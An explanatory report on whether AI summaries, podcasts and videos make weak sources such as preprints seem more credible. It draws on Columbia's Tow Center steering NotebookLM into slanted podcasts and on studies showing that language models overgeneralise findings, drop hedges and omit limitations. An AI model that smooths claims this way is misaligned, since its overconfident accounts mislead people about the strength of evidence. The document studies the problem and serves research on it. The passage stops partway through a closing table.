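# Whether AI summaries, podcasts and videos make weak sources seem more credible

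## How AI tools convert documents, and what readers normally use to judge a source

AI conversion tools turn a document into another form, such as a short summary, a podcast with two synthetic hosts, or a narrated video. They accept nearly any text, whether it is a clinical trial from a medical journal, a draft that no outside expert has read, or an amateur's theory of gravity, and the results can sound much alike. This has led to a worry about credibility laundering, in which converting a weak source makes it seem more credible without adding any evidence for it.

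Experiments are needed to test whether audiences really respond that way. It helps to first know which clues people normally use to judge a document, and what happens to those clues when an AI tool turns the document into a podcast or video.

### Peer review, preprints, retractions and fringe claims

A document's evidential status is how thoroughly other people have checked it and how well the evidence supports its claims. For research papers, the main check is peer review. A journal editor sends the manuscript to outside experts, who look for weaknesses in its assumptions, methods and conclusions. The editor usually publishes the paper only after the authors have dealt with the experts' concerns.

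That account comes from medRxiv, a website where health researchers post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Authors post them because review can take a long time and other scientists may want the findings sooner. Staff at medRxiv screen each submission, usually within two to four days, for plagiarism, non-scientific content and material that could endanger patients or the public, but they do not certify that the findings are right.

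A retraction is a journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper, whether because of an honest mistake or fraud. Authors who no longer stand by a preprint can withdraw it, which is roughly equivalent. When this happens on medRxiv, the site posts the reason and stamps "Withdrawn" on the PDF of every version, but keeps the original available.

Fringe claims carry no official mark at all. A fringe claim conflicts with well-established findings, and specialists have rejected it or never taken it up. No institution keeps a register of them, so a reader has to infer the status from other things, such as the absence of a journal or of anyone in the field who cites the work. (Continental drift spent about half a century in this category.)

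Readers can learn something from these categories about how a source was checked, but much less about whether it is true. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, considered unreviewed work good enough to cite in its June 2020 guidance on chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine. The guidance cited eight articles that questioned whether the drugs worked against COVID-19, and five of them were medRxiv preprints, according to *Who's Guarding the Gate?*, an article on what unreviewed research means for the teaching of family medicine.

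Peer-reviewed work can also be worthless. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research papers, have got so many past reviewers that publishers now sometimes retract hundreds or thousands of articles at once. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, rewrote its retraction guidelines in 2025 mainly for this reason, its chair, Nancy Chescheir, explained in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. In the same article, Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland academic who looks for flawed papers, complained that many months can pass between a decision to retract and the notice. During that time, the paper looks as sound as any other. Peer review makes a paper more likely to be right but doesn't guarantee it.

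### What a reader of the original can see

The original paper contains several details that help a reader judge it. The top of the paper lists the journal, the authors and their institutions. The methods section states how many participants there were and whether there was a comparison group. Near the end, the authors usually acknowledge some limits and often declare who paid for the work.

*Preprints in the Public Eye* (2021), from ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes preprints, recommends that servers state clearly on each paper's web page that it is a preprint, show the server's name or logo, and briefly explain what screening the paper went through. For clinical research, it also recommends a statement that nobody should use the preprint to inform clinical practice.

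The people who run medRxiv urge journalists and others who report on medical preprints to emphasize that the medical community has yet to evaluate the work and that it may be wrong. So there is already a norm for retelling research, at least for people reporting on medicine. AI podcast tools now do a similar job, and whether their podcasts include the same warnings depends on how the tools' makers built them.

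Many people who read original papers cannot tell a respectable journal from a bad one, or skip the limitations. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), a post on the blog of the publisher MDPI, acknowledges that retraction notices differ widely in detail, wording and openness. A saved PDF also does not update when the journal retracts the paper. A fair comparison would therefore set converted versions against originals as read by people with incomplete information about a source's credibility and uneven skill at using it.

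### From upload to audio file

NotebookLM, a research tool that Google built on its Gemini language models, is the best-documented example of conversion. On September 11, 2024, Google added Audio Overview, which turns a user's documents into a conversation between two synthetic voices. To generate one, a user opens NotebookLM, creates a notebook, adds at least one source and clicks "Generate" (Wang, 2024, *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources*).

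**Upload.** The source can be a PDF, a set of slides, pasted text, a web link or a YouTube video. Information about its status is easiest to get at this stage. A journal article normally carries the journal's name and a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the paper's current web page. For a withdrawn medRxiv preprint, the DOI leads to the withdrawal statement, so software that followed it would find the withdrawal even if the user had uploaded an old, unmarked copy. But preprint servers miss many of the links they are supposed to add when a journal publishes the finished paper. Pasted text may also arrive with no journal name, banner or identifier, which leaves the software with only the content to assess.

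A language model then writes the dialogue. *NotebookLM's automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective* (Willison, 2024) quotes an interview in which Steven Johnson, editorial director of Google Labs, described the stages. The model drafts an outline, revises it, writes a detailed script, critiques the script and rewrites it in response. A last pass adds "disfluencies," the pauses, banter and stray "likes" of real talk, because, Johnson said, nobody can listen to two robots talking to each other.

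Johnson said in Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* (2024) that the instruction for the script amounts to "whatever it is, make it interesting." His team chose the cheerful default tone to evoke a great radio show. The tool at first applied that tone to every source, though a later option lets users change it. In Sequoia Capital's *Google NotebookLM's Raiza Martin and Jason Spielman*, Martin, then NotebookLM's product lead, spoke of "some editorial liberty" between upload and podcast. One of the moments that surprised Martin most came when a user uploaded a long document consisting of two toilet words repeated over and over, and the tool made a podcast from it. Spielman, the design lead, called the result "fantastic." The example suggests that the system had no minimum standard for the sources it would turn into a podcast.

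At this stage the model's input includes the uploaded text, so the script could mention any preprint notice or limitations section that survived the upload. But every stage Johnson listed concerns the quality of the script, and none checks the standing of the source. One user, Jaden Geller, got the synthetic hosts to describe their own instructions, which they said included a "neutral stance" on controversial topics. A model's description of its own prompt is poor evidence of what the prompt contains. If this one is accurate, though, the default stance is generous to theories that specialists reject.

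Google's current help page, *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM*, describes a box for custom instructions, where users can ask for what the default leaves out. A careful user could tell the hosts to call the paper a preprint, but a user who wants to promote a weak paper has no reason to. The page also lists formats other than the standard "Deep Dive," including a single-voice brief of under two minutes, a debate, and a critique meant for material such as essays and design documents.

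**Voice or video.** Next, speech software reads the script aloud. Willison thought the software was probably SoundStorm, a Google research system that produces 30 seconds of dialogue in half a second, using only a transcript marked with speaker turns and a short sample of each voice. If so, the software never receives the source document and cannot restore a caveat missing from the script.

Video involves more choices. Google introduced Cinematic Video Overviews in March 2026. *Generate your own Cinematic Video Overviews in NotebookLM* (Aykroyd, 2026) describes Gemini as a "creative director" that makes hundreds of decisions about structure and style. These decisions include the genre. Gemini chooses whichever best tells the story of the sources, such as a tutorial or a documentary, according to NotebookLM posts reproduced by the Japanese outlet PC Watch. A preprint can thus become a documentary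 because that form suits the material.

Google's help page gives three ways to share audio made in NotebookLM. A user who sends a link to the audio or shares the notebook itself must also give the recipient access to the full notebook, which should let the recipient see the uploaded sources. A user who downloads the audio gets only a sound file. Once that file is on a podcast platform, listeners know only what the hosts mention about the source and what the uploader wrote in the description. They also can't put questions to the hosts, because NotebookLM's interactive mode doesn't work through shared links or in downloaded files. If the source is a paper and a journal later retracts it, the notice goes on the paper's web page, where the podcast's audience is unlikely to see it.

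Google has disclosed the product's limits. In the launch post, Wang warned that the discussions are not "a comprehensive or objective view of a topic." On its help page, Google calls them "an objective reflection of your source content." The two statements are consistent because the second is about faithfulness, meaning accuracy about what the source says. A faithful podcast about a false paper will repeat the paper's false claims.

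### How many people use converted versions

AI summaries reach far more people than AI podcasts do, mainly through search engines, which now place them above the usual list of links. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Sixty percent said they read these summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. The share who said they read them was 72% among adults under 30 and 38% among those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*).

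In Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025), a smaller group, one US adult in ten, reported reading only the summary and never scrolling down to the results. This figure is perhaps more relevant to status signals, because these people have no chance to see the journal's name or the preprint banner. Both surveys rely on people's memory of their own habits, and neither measures how often the underlying sources are weak.

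Most figures for audio come from companies with products to sell. Inception Point AI listed 4,749 AI-generated shows and claimed 3,000 new episodes a week, according to Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows*. In September 2026 its chief executive, Jeanine Wright, suggested that some of it may have been a publicity stunt, as the trade newsletter Podnews reported in *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026). The number of shows is more credible than any estimate of the audience.

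Larger firms now offer AI podcasting too. In December 2025 the Washington Post launched a personalized AI podcast that builds episodes around each user's reading history, according to OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025). The Post knows where the material comes from because it published the articles. Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent, is more open-ended. It became available in the United States in September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). By November 11 it appeared able to research a podcast, record it with artificial voices and host it on Meta's servers, where Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta's Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) counted more than 20 shows. That is a very small number, but it is new that one product seems to cover every step from finding the material to publishing the episode,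 so that a person need not read the sources at any point.

### What studies of credibility measure

Researchers can test the effect of a converted document by asking people several questions, and the answers may not agree. Suppose someone hears a podcast made from a preprint that reports that a magnesium supplement improved sleep in 30 volunteers.

| Outcome | What it captures | How a study might measure it |
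|---|---|---|
| Perceived credibility | How trustworthy or accurate the message or its source seems | "How trustworthy was what you heard?" |
| Belief in a claim | Whether the person thinks the claim is true | "Magnesium improves sleep. How likely is this to be true?" |
| Attitude change | A shift in how favorably the person regards something | The same question about supplements, before and after listening |
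| Intention to act | What the person plans to do | "How likely are you to buy magnesium this month?" |
| Discernment | The gap between the credibility people give strong sources and weak ones | Ratings of both kinds of source, one subtracted from the other |

A listener can find the podcast trustworthy but still doubt the claim because they tried magnesium and slept badly. Another may have already believed the claim, so the podcast doesn't change their mind. A third may be convinced but never buy any magnesium. A result on one row of the table is therefore weak evidence about the others, and even intention only roughly predicts what people do.

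Discernment needs the most care, because it can stay the same when ratings change. If people who read the originals rate a solid trial 5.5 out of 7 and the magnesium preprint 3.5, discernment is the difference between the two ratings, 2 points. If podcast versions score 6 and 4, both sources have gained half a point, and listeners separate them as well as before. If instead the trial stays at 5.5 and the preprint rises to 4.5, discernment has halved. Likewise, a warning that lowers both ratings by a full point will look like a success in any study that tested only the preprint, even though it has only made people more suspicious of all sources, including good trials.

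It can also be unclear what people are rating. A participant who gives "the podcast" a 6 may be rating the hosts, the production, the claim about magnesium or the paper behind it. A high score for pleasant voices does not by itself show credibility laundering, which concerns the paper and its claims.

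## What counts as credibility laundering

Suppose people who read the magnesium preprint rate its claim about sleep at 3.5 out of 7, while similar people who hear the podcast rate it at 4.5. The podcast contains no facts about magnesium beyond those in the preprint. The extra point is laundered credibility, because the weak source gained it from being converted into a podcast and not from new evidence.

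The hard part of this definition is deciding what counts as "new evidence." *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) offers a usable test, although it is about software, not human audiences. In its definition, a poorly supported claim gains standing by passing through a trusted interface, even though no step adds an observation or a validated rule of inference. In one example, an AI agent consults a "risk expert" tool that is only another language model, but the agent's software records the tool's answer, "High risk," as if it were a reading from a database. We can apply the same test to a podcast by asking what observations or sound reasoning the conversion added. If the script draws only on the uploaded paper, the conversion will usually have added none.

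A good explanation can also make a claim more believable. A listener who couldn't follow the paper's statistics may learn from the podcast why a comparison group matters, and may believe the claim more because they now understand evidence that was already in the paper. Ordinary popularisation does this too, and it shouldn't count as laundering. A fairer baseline is the confidence of a competent reader who understood the paper and knew that no outside expert had reviewed it. Podcast listeners who end up as confident as that reader have learned something. If they end up more confident, something other than a better understanding of the evidence must explain the difference. An experiment that compares only ordinary readers with ordinary listeners can't fully separate the effect of better understanding from this extra confidence.

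### Idea laundering and information laundering

The worry is older than generative AI. In *Meet the Press* (Washington Monthly, 2003), the journalist Nicholas Confessore investigated a website called Tech Central Station and wrote about "idea laundering". The site looked like an opinion magazine, but a lobbying firm published it, and companies including Microsoft and AT&T sponsored it. Its host, the columnist James Glassman, had written about the government's case against Microsoft once before 2000. After Microsoft became a sponsor, he attacked the case in nearly two dozen columns for the site. Confessore wrote that the same argument has more impact coming from a seemingly independent journalist than from a lobbyist. The argument need not be false, and Confessore allowed that most of the site's writers already held the opinions they published.

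In the comments on Farrell's *Flack Central Station* (2003), a blog post about the article, one reader objected that an argument stands or falls on its premises and logic, whoever makes it. On that view, a podcast that omits the journal's name leaves out only a distraction. Another reader replied that people lack the time and skill to evaluate every argument, and that trust matters most when they can't practically check the evidence. The reply seems right for research, because a listener can't use logic alone to find out whether the 30 volunteers slept better, or whether they existed.

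Adam Klein, a communication scholar, developed a theory of "information laundering" in 2012 to explain how hate groups gain legitimacy online. Klein's *Hate Speech in the Information Age* (2017) describes how search engines, political blogs and social networks can inadvertently turn hate speech into accepted knowledge. Other writers borrowed the stages of money laundering. The German Marshall Fund's *Online Information Laundering* describes these stages as placement, when someone first posts misleading material; layering, when intermediaries pass it on and obscure its origin; and integration, when trusted outlets or large numbers of real users adopt it.

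Arjomand's *Information Laundering and Globalized Media* illustrates the stages with a Cold War case. Soviet intelligence placed a story in Al Siyassa, a Kuwaiti daily, alleging CIA plots to assassinate Indira Gandhi. Three leading Indian newspapers reproduced it in December 1972. Because Al Siyassa was known for independence and moderation, the claim seemed credible by the time it reached India, where communist members of parliament demanded an investigation.

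Arjomand distinguishes laundering, which borrows the reputation of the organizations that pass information along, from "cloaking," in which one organization imitates the look and language of a legitimate one. By that standard, an AI podcast about a crank paper is mostly cloaking, because its synthetic hosts have no reputation and only sound like people who might. An AI summary at the top of Google's results is closer to laundering in the older sense, because many readers trust Google. Credibility laundering includes both, since in both cases a weak source gains credibility it hasn't earned. But the distinction is a reason to expect podcasts to add less credibility than the metaphor suggests. Arjomand thinks style has a limited effect on discerning audiences, who also look for a reputation built up over years.

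### Why neither intent nor inaccuracy is necessary

*Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region* (Carrasco Rodríguez, 2020), a study of pro-Kremlin media for a NATO-accredited research center, has the strictest definition of information laundering. The study covers 32 cases involving 570 participants. Under its definition, hostile actors run a campaign with false or deceitful information, and a network of intermediaries gradually distorts it and obscures the original source. Sharing an unaltered article doesn't count. Almost none of this applies to a student who turns a preprint into a podcast. But some participants in these campaigns don't know they are taking part, so only the organizers need a motive.

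When AI converts a source, there may be no one organizing the laundering. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) applies the term "evidential laundering" to the debate over machine consciousness. One group collects a model's training text, another curates it, and others question the model and evaluate its answers. None of them does anything wrong, yet people end up citing the model's statements about its own consciousness as independent evidence, even though training produced those statements. A podcast can also come about without wrongdoing, from researchers who labeled their preprint properly, engineers who wanted lively dialogue and a user who liked the result.

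A definition that required intent would exclude that podcast. It would also be hard to use in an experiment, which can measure what listeners believe but not what the uploader intended. The drawback of leaving intent out is that "laundering" sounds like an accusation. Here the word describes only what happened to the source's credibility, not whether anyone deserves blame.

Laundering doesn't require inaccuracy either. Bellingcat's *The Information Laundromat*, a guide to a tool for tracing copied articles, defines content laundering as republishing material in ways that mask its original publisher. Under that definition, every word of the copy can be accurate. Laundering therefore differs from hallucination, which *New Sources of Inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) defines as plausible AI output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information. An invented second magnesium trial in a podcast would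 be a hallucination, but a podcast that reports the real trial correctly may still be laundering if it leaves listeners thinking the question is settled.

The line between hallucination and laundering is not always clear. Shao's opening example is from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao classes this as a hallucination, but it looks at least as much like laundering, because someone had actually written the story and the AI Overview left out that it was a joke.

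Deepfakes are easier to distinguish from credibility laundering. A deepfake deceives people about who is speaking or what a camera recorded, whereas a NotebookLM podcast can make a weak paper seem more credible without impersonating anyone. A channel on which a fake doctor reads out a weak study would have both problems.

### Related ideas about AI answers

Beers (2025), in *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, describes an "algorithmic laundering of pseudoscience." Beers searched Google for how many transgender people detransition, or return to publicly identifying with the sex they were assigned at birth. According to the AI summary, the rate was probably low but there was no definitive consensus. Its only source was a blog post by the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, a group that the Southern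 Poverty Law Center, an advocacy organization, calls a hub of pseudoscience. Google returned summaries for 18 of Beers's next 20 queries, and all 18 drew on sources that the society sponsored or had sponsored.

The finding depends on these labels, which come from Beers and the law center. The society had paid the open-access fees for two of the three peer-reviewed articles cited in the original summary. That is a reason to look at the articles carefully, but paying a fee doesn't invalidate the peer review or, by itself, make them weak sources.

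Beers's other case fits credibility laundering better. For the query "is my child trans or confused," Google's summary advised worried parents to contact a therapist who specializes in gender identity. It cited a blog post from Unleash the Gospel, a Christian organization. According to Beers, the post recommended a therapist with a Christian perspective, to reverse the child's identification. The summary omitted the religious language, so readers lost a clue to the kind of advice they were getting. Beers calls this "sanitizing." The essay contains no test of how readers responded.

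Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that many readers treat fluent writing as a sign of truth, and that AI answers gain credibility by appearing inside tools people already trust, such as search engines and email programs. "Trustwashing" appears only in the headline. The article itself describes a "trust trap," in which people come to rely on quick answers and gradually question them less, whereas a page of links prompted them to open several sources and compare. This is a plausible account of how laundering could work, but it covers more than laundering, because people can trust an AI answer too much even when all its sources are excellent.

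The closest recent idea comes from *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026). The paper uses "uncertainty laundering" for the process that turns weakly supported AI output into a polished product without its original uncertainty, and "legitimacy laundering" for cases where the documents an AI system retrieves lend authority to a conclusion they don't support. It is a perspective article and doesn't estimate how often either happens. The podcast Darnley's Cyber Café uses the phrase "credibility laundering" itself, but more narrowly, for a chatbot that cites a website written by another AI and so appears to have a source.

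### Four podcasts about one nomination

In late 2024 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tried to make misleading podcasts with NotebookLM, and described the results in Columbia Journalism Review's *Plotting with Podcasts* (2024). The podcasts were about Donald Trump's nomination of Matt Gaetz as attorney general on November 13. Gaetz faced allegations involving sex and drugs, and withdrew eight days later. The center divided articles published on the day of the nomination into two sets, one from mainstream outlets such as Reuters, CNN and the New York Times, and one from conservative-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. It made two podcasts from each set.

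| Podcast | Articles | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainstream | None reported | Dwelt on the controversy and the investigations |
| 2 | Conservative-leaning | None reported | More favorable, with frequent mentions of the outlets |
| 3 | Mainstream | Be very positive, leave out sex scandals, name all sources | Favorable, and opened with a list of the outlets |
| 4 | Conservative-leaning | Be very positive, leave out sex scandals, name no sources | Most favorable, with no outlets named |

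In podcast 3, a host began by reading out the names of ABC News, the Associated Press, CNN and the other outlets, which the center thought helped legitimize what followed. The hosts then praised Gaetz as a "disruptor" without giving details of the allegations. The instructions to be positive didn't work perfectly, since the hosts also compared him with past attorneys general including John Mitchell, of the Watergate scandal. But the same articles had produced a much more critical program when nobody asked for a positive one.

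The source names in podcast 3 were therefore accurate but misleading, because listeners could reasonably have taken them as a sign that Reuters and CNN had reported the story this way. Kasneci and Kasneci call this legitimacy laundering, since the podcast gave its slant the authority of strong sources that didn't support it. It isn't credibility laundering, which starts from a weak source, but it shows that naming sources is a useful status signal only if the conversion is also faithful to them.

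Podcast 4 comes closer to credibility laundering. One host briefly raised the House ethics investigation into Gaetz, and the other dismissed it as "no longer a factor." The hosts also praised Gaetz as an advocate of criminal justice reform, a claim absent from the mainstream articles. Listeners could not tell that all the material came from conservative-leaning outlets. The center judged that hiding this, together with the other instructions, made the podcast even more persuasive.

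That was the center's own opinion, as it didn't play the podcasts to any listeners. The four versions also couldn't have isolated the effect of hiding the sources. Podcasts 3 and 4 used different articles, and podcast 4 differed from podcast 2 in tone and permitted subjects as well as in whether the outlets were named. A proper test would need another podcast made from the conservative articles, with the same positive instructions but with the outlets named, and would need to play both versions to listeners.

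The hidden sources may also not have been weak, since a partisan outlet can report a nomination accurately. Arjomand calls information "dirty" to the extent that people would interpret it differently if they knew where it came from, which depends on the audience. Someone who trusts Breitbart more than CNN might have found podcast 4 more convincing with the names left in. But the strength of evidence shouldn't depend on what a listener thinks of the publisher.

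The center chose podcast 4 to publish, labeled it as research, and disclosed its sources and prompts. Uploading it to Spotify took less than fifteen minutes. Neither Spotify nor the hosting service required disclosure that AI had made it, so another uploader could have left the label off.

### Hard cases

A podcast could accurately repeat every claim in a crank paper in which an amateur explains gravity by magnetism, and add no claims of its own. If listeners find the theory more believable than the paper's readers do, this is a clear case of credibility laundering, because inaccuracy can't explain the difference. If listeners dismiss the theory, no laundering has occurred. Nobody can therefore identify laundering from the audio alone, although some features of the audio can make it more or less likely.

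Confidence can be laundered even when the claim turns out to be true. Suppose a trial with 3,000 people confirms the magnesium preprint's result two years later. Listeners who believed the podcast were correct, but their extra confidence was still laundered, because nothing known at the time justified it. Philosophers call similar situations Gettier cases, in which a person has a reason for a true belief but the reason isn't properly connected to what makes the belief true. Romanchuk and Bondar analyze semantic laundering in these terms. It is a little awkward that laundering can sometimes move people toward the truth, but the same treatment would have given the same boost to a preprint that later failed. Any further rise in confidence after the large trial is not laundering, because the trial is new evidence.

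A human presenter who reads out a press release without checking it also adds no evidence, and may mislead listeners in the same way. Journalists call this "churnalism," and Arjomand treats it as a form of information laundering. The only reason not to count it as credibility laundering is that the term is about AI tools.

But many human presenters turn down stories, call other experts and have a reputation to lose, so their enthusiasm is at least weak evidence that a paper deserves attention. A tool that made a cheerful podcast from two toilet words will mislead listeners who have learned to rely on that enthusiasm, because its hosts sound just as interested even though nobody has chosen the paper over a worse one.

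Finally, people can launder a source for themselves, even though they chose and uploaded the document. Someone who saves a PDF from a social media post and turns it into a podcast without reading it may not know it's a preprint. Someone who does know could still find the podcast more convincing than the paper. That would count too, because the definition requires a rise in credibility, not ignorance of the source, though ignorance probably makes the rise larger.

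People can also remember a claim but forget where it came from. *Blurring the Source* (Wilbur, 2026) reviews psychological research on this and proposes the term "attribution decay" for the loss of source cues as a claim circulates. Wilbur's own data, 200 Kremlin-aligned texts, show how writers blur attribution but don't measure what readers remember. Still, the memory research suggests that an uploader who discounts the magnesium podcast at first may repeat its claim a month later without the same skepticism.

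### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting AI conversion to launder weak sources has four premises:

1. Conversion removes information about the source's status.
2. Conversion adds production cues, such as fluent hosts and studio sound.
3. Audiences use those cues to judge credibility.
4. Audiences don't correct for them, for example by remembering that the tool would make almost any document sound this good.

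Researchers can check whether conversion removes status information and adds polish by comparing documents with their converted versions. The Tow Center's findings are mixed. Its hosts often named Breitbart and other outlets without being told to, but stopped as soon as a user asked them to. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), the ratio of certain to tentative wording was 0.49 in two AI systems that searched the web and 0.39 in a GPT model that didn't. This is consistent with AI answers losing hedges, but the comparison is between AI answers, not between the answers and their sources. Only experiments can show whether audiences rely on production cues and whether they correct for them.

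Losing status information should also affect ratings differently from adding polish. In the earlier example, the solid trial was rated 5.5 and the magnesium preprint 3.5. Without the journal's name to raise the trial's rating or the warning banner to lower the preprint's, the ratings might move to 5 and 4. If polish then adds half a point to each, they end at 5.5 and 4.5. The preprint has gained a full point, and discernment has fallen from 2 points to 1.

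Now suppose listeners do correct their ratings by taking a point off anything they know an AI made. The preprint returns to 3.5, so the definition no longer counts this as laundering, but discernment is still only 1 point. To restore the original gap, listeners would have to mark down the preprint and not the trial, which they can do only if they can find out which is which.

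## What AI conversion removes from a source and what it adds

An AI summary, podcast or video can hide a source's weakness by leaving out facts about the source, such as that it hasn't been peer reviewed. It can also state the finding more broadly or firmly than the source did, perhaps by dropping a "may" or the number of people in the trial. Researchers have measured broadened findings much more often than missing facts about the source, probably because they can compare a summary's wording with the paper's.

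### How summaries broaden a finding

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as the *Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarized 100 full-length clinical articles. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3.

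Two researchers coded every text as "generalized" or "restricted." A text counted as generalized if its results included at least one of these:

- A generic claim, which describes a whole category of people or things and not just the ones studied. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that purpose.
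- A claim in the present tense. In one trial, drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- A recommendation. The authors of one paper wrote that their findings had "immediate implications for government communicators." Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

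A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them again and mostly agreed.

For the full-length articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the AI summaries as in the articles, and 4.85 times as high as in experts' summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

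An odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is. If a fifth of the articles had generalized conclusions, the odds would be one to four, and multiplying them by 6.72 would raise the share to about 63%. That is roughly three times the original share, which is still a large difference.

The results for abstracts varied widely by model. The table shows how many of the summaries had generalized conclusions when Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked the model to summarize each of the 100 medical abstracts, and when they also told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

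| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy backfired with every model the researchers tried it on except Claude. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this explanation. They also concluded that none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. This understates the change made by Claude 3.7, which doubled the share of generalized conclusions. ChatGPT-4.5's share was only one point higher than Claude 3.7's, but it was classed as significantly different from the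 abstracts.

The coding can count a summary as generalized just for changing the abstract's "was associated" to "is associated," which many readers would hardly notice. Many of the broader claims also kept words such as "suggests" and "may." Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, as it probably did for some large trials.

All the sources came from top journals, so the results don't directly show what happens to weak ones. But the same rewriting should mislead people more when the source is weak. "Magnesium improves sleep" would slightly exaggerate the findings of a trial with 3,000 people, but greatly exaggerate those of a preprint with 30.

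### What newer models do

All ten of those models are now out of date. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. Each system had to read many sources and write a report with citations, which is harder than summarizing one paper.

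The researchers looked for "smoothing," where a report draws a conclusion that some of its sources support but that is stronger than the sources justify as a whole. Their software extracted each report's main conclusions. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An automated judge compared the conclusion with this evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. One report concluded that a newer method of generating images looked more promising than one built around Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. A paper it cited found that people preferred the newer method's pictures, but in the same paper's results table, the newer method scored lower on a standard test.

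On the largest of the four sets of questions, 27% of Sol's conclusions and 29% of Luna's scored 3 or more, the level the researchers consider materially misleading. The share was just over half for Opus 5.5, about 60% for Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research, so the problem persists in newer models. Claude stayed closest to the originals in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, but here OpenAI's models did better. The tasks differ too much to tell whether either company's models have improved or declined.

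Part of the explanation may be that models don't treat broad claims as mistakes. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated generic scientific claims more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generic claims for reporting science, while the human participants clearly didn't.

Models do better on narrower questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made nothing up and distorted nothing in 75 answers each. But all four models left out points that human experts had included, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most, so an answer with no false statements can still omit a limitation that the reader needs.

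Repeated rewriting is another risk, because NotebookLM drafts, critiques and rewrites its podcast scripts. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how certain texts sounded as models repeatedly rewrote them, and found that most models tended to make them sound more certain. The change came mostly in the first rewrite for scientific texts but built up over successive rewrites for medical ones. In one case, Qwen3 8B, a small model, paraphrased a radiologist's tentative reading of a scan as a definite conclusion.

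### When a tool relies on the abstract

A user who uploads a PDF usually gives the tool the whole paper. A tool that searches the web may find only the abstract if the rest is behind a paywall. Even when the full text is available, the tool may not read it. In tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

This matters if authors make stronger claims in their abstracts than elsewhere. Thelwall (2026) tested this in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* by giving OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B the full text of papers from eight journals. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. About 14,000 papers received all three ratings. In six of the journals, which covered fields such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the model rated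 claims weakest in the discussion, where authors usually consider what might be wrong with their results. The ratings differed little between sections in the humanities and social science journals.

Thelwall used only one model and one publisher, MDPI, and acknowledges that others might give different results. Thelwall also didn't check the results against human ratings, and considered this unnecessary because the question was how a model would interpret the text. A larger limitation is that the model had the whole paper every time and never wrote a summary. The results suggest that abstracts are a more confident starting point for summaries than full texts, but a direct test would have a model summarize the same papers twice, once from the abstract and once from the full text.

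Abstracts may also be getting more confident. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. This is probably because researchers now write with AI help. Comparing summaries with abstracts would not reveal this loss, because the hedges are already missing from the abstracts.

Thelwall's paper is itself a preprint, so its conclusion can illustrate how a hedged finding becomes a general one. The three rewrites in this table are invented.

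| Version | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Thelwall's conclusion, partly paraphrased | When language models summarize research from abstracts because they can't access the full texts, "they may express the results with too much certainty" | |
| Invented rewrite 1 | When AI tools work from abstracts, they express results with too much certainty. | "May" has gone |
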